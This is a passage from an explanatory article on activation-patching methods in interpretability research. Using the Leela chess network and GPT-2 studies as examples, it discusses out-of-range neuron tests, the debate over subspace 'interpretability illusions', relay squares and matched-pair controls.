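A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each patched run but limited every later neuron to the range it had shown in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the answer then lost much of its lead, it had depended on abnormal activity. This test scored 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

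In unmodified models, none of the successful whole-vector patches failed the test, and almost none of the mean-difference patches did. This is fairly reassuring for the kind of patching used on Leela. But in models with planted pathways, the test caught at most 2.6% of the misleading patches that relied on abnormal combinations of neuron activations, compared with 80% to 94% of those that pushed single neurons out of range. Nobody appears to have run the test on a chess network. A version for Leela would have to cover the neurons on all 64 squares and compare each run with ordinary positions of similar value.

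A simpler test for general disruption is to patch g8 from a different position in which the king has the same shelter. If the evaluation changes about as much as it does when the shelter differs, mixing activations from two positions probably caused the change.

The inputs can also be unusual. In Sandmann and colleagues' work, only the altered positions have a substitute game history in place of their own, so a patch might transfer an effect of that history along with the effect of the edit. Patching from a run of the unaltered board with the same substitute history would show how large the history's effect is.

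### A direction that opens an unused pathway

Patching along a direction carries a further risk, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. It arises when a direction combines two unrelated ones:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

The disconnected direction differs between the two inputs, but later layers ignore it. The dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value for both inputs. If the two activations differ by Δ along the disconnected direction, patching along v changes the activation by

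(Δ/2)(v_disconnected + v_dormant)

Half of a difference that had no effect now goes into a direction that has one.

Suppose the hidden units of a feed-forward layer on g1 record the loss of the g2 pawn in a direction that the layer's output ignores, with Δ = 4. Increasing the value along a second direction would lower White's evaluation, but that value is the same with and without the pawn. Patching all the hidden units changes the value along the first direction by 4 and along the second by 0, so the evaluation stays the same. Patching along v changes both values by 2, so the evaluation falls.

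This illusion can easily arise in feed-forward layers, because they compress many hidden units into a smaller vector. In T82, they compress 1,024 units into 768 numbers, so at least 256 of the hidden dimensions, a quarter of the total, have no effect on the output. In a more typical transformer, the share would be about three quarters. Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

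They found an apparent case in GPT-2. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer seemed to change the model's information about the order of two names, though earlier research had found that this layer contributed very little.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects sound explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether the patch still works. They applied it to a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

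output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Both sides agree that h₃ carries the signal. Replacing its value for x = 1 with its value for x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. If we remove the ignored part of the direction, the same patch raises the output to only 1.8, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect and looks like an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patches in feed-forward layers made the model give the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, while it normally solves the task 91.6% of the time. They would regard a confirmed case as a discovery about the network's structure, not an illusion.

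Later results give some support to each side. Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until patching it produces the desired output. When they planted pathways that pushed single neurons out of range on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the method's successes relied on those pathways. So training a direction for its effect can lead to an unused pathway if one exists. But in Pythia-6.9B, which they left unmodified, the method still succeeded 2,232 times after they excluded the main direction and the largest component of the activations. None of these successes relied on neurons outside their normal range, which suggests that the real signal extends over many directions.

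*Whose Effect Is It?* offers a practical check that doesn't depend on who is right about the term. To a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole:

effect of the whole = effect of the direction + effect of the rest

If patching the whole token lowers Leela's win log odds by 1 but patching one direction lowers them by 3, the rest of the patch must raise them by about 2. The direction's larger effect doesn't mean it isolates the concept more cleanly.

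Directions trained to maximize their effect often have a larger effect than replacing the entire input. In six small language models, directions trained this way to change a review's sentiment had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the entire input. Training them to match that effect instead removed most of the excess. Any study that patches a direction in Leela should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole token at the same square and layer.

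### A relay square mistaken for the source

A square can have a large effect because it passes on information from another square. In the knight sacrifice, someone who patched only the late layers might conclude that g6 is where Leela computes the mate, but Jenner and colleagues traced part of the information on g6 back to h4.

The same mistake is easy to make with king safety. If g1 becomes important after layer 9, Leela may have computed the safety of the king's shelter on g1, or it may have done so earlier on f2, g2 and h2 and then moved the result to g1.

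A researcher can test whether information from g2 travels through g1 by patching g2 after layer 5 while holding the attention outputs that arrive on g1 at their clean values. If the patch loses most of its effect, the information was travelling through g1. The researcher can then patch only the feed-forward outputs on g1. A large effect would suggest that some of the computation happens on g1, although the feed-forward layers might also just amplify a signal that has already arrived.

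Another useful test is to spoil the same attack for different reasons. In the knight sacrifice, one altered position could block the rook's check with a pawn on h6, and another could have a black piece guard h4. If a square's activations encode only whether the attack works, patching them should have a similar effect in both cases, but if they help encode whether the file is blocked, the effect should be larger in the pawn case.

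### Matched pairs and predictions

Defenders of patching can accept that some large effects aren't meaningful and still argue that a concept should explain a pattern across many patches, including those that should have no effect. Grant and colleagues are similarly optimistic that large and varied sets of interventions will be enough for many practical purposes.

Litman's work on the supposed fork detector in Maia-3 shows how such a pattern can overturn a first impression. The tests in *Fork around and find out part 3* then covered other knight moves, divided by whether they were good and whether they attacked anything:

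| Knight move | Average change in the move's score without the head |
|---|---|
| Good, with a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good, quiet | −0.30 |
| Bad, with a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, quiet | +0.78 |

A negative number means the head normally supports the move, and a positive number means the head suppresses it. The head also suppresses empty attacks on a queen, as the scores for those moves rose by 0.56 without it. Litman could not have found this by testing only forks, no matter how many.

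The most useful control for Leela's evaluation would be an unrelated change to the position that shifts the evaluation by the same amount. Suppose removing the g2 pawn lowers the win log odds by 1.5, and patching g1 after layer 8 accounts for 60% of that fall. The control could be moving a knight on the far wing to a bad square, if that also lowers the log odds by about 1.5. If patching g1 accounts for 60% of that fall too, g1 probably carries the overall evaluation rather than king safety in particular. This control serves the same purpose for minimal pairs as the placebo direction did in the pin study.

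Before running the other controls, the researcher can write down what each should show:

| Control | If g1 carries information about the king's shelter | Result that would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the f2 or h2 pawn instead | g1 has a large effect again | Only the g2 pawn matters |
| Put the king on c1 and remove a pawn in front of it | The effect moves to c1 | The effect stays on g1 |
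| Remove both queens | The effect becomes smaller | The effect stays the same |
| Patch g1 from another position with the same shelter | The evaluation hardly changes | It changes about as much as before |
| Denoise g1 | Part of the evaluation returns | Nothing returns, so g1 isn't enough alone |

An idea that fails one of these tests may still be partly right. If denoising restores nothing, for example, the shelter may matter on g1 but only together with f2. The researcher can then patch both squares and test the revised claim on new pairs.

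New pairs are essential because the largest of a full map's 960 entries is probably large partly by chance. The researcher should choose the squares and layers on one set of games and measure their effects on another. A stronger test is to predict how much each new patch will change the evaluation. These predictions should be more accurate than those of a simple rule, such as assuming that g1 always accounts for the same share of the total difference. If they aren't, the theory about king safety adds nothing to what the map already shows.

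Kadu and colleagues set an example for this kind of test. After finding that the two GPT-2 heads interacted little, they fixed their criteria in advance and repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts. The effects met both size criteria in all eight sentence patterns.
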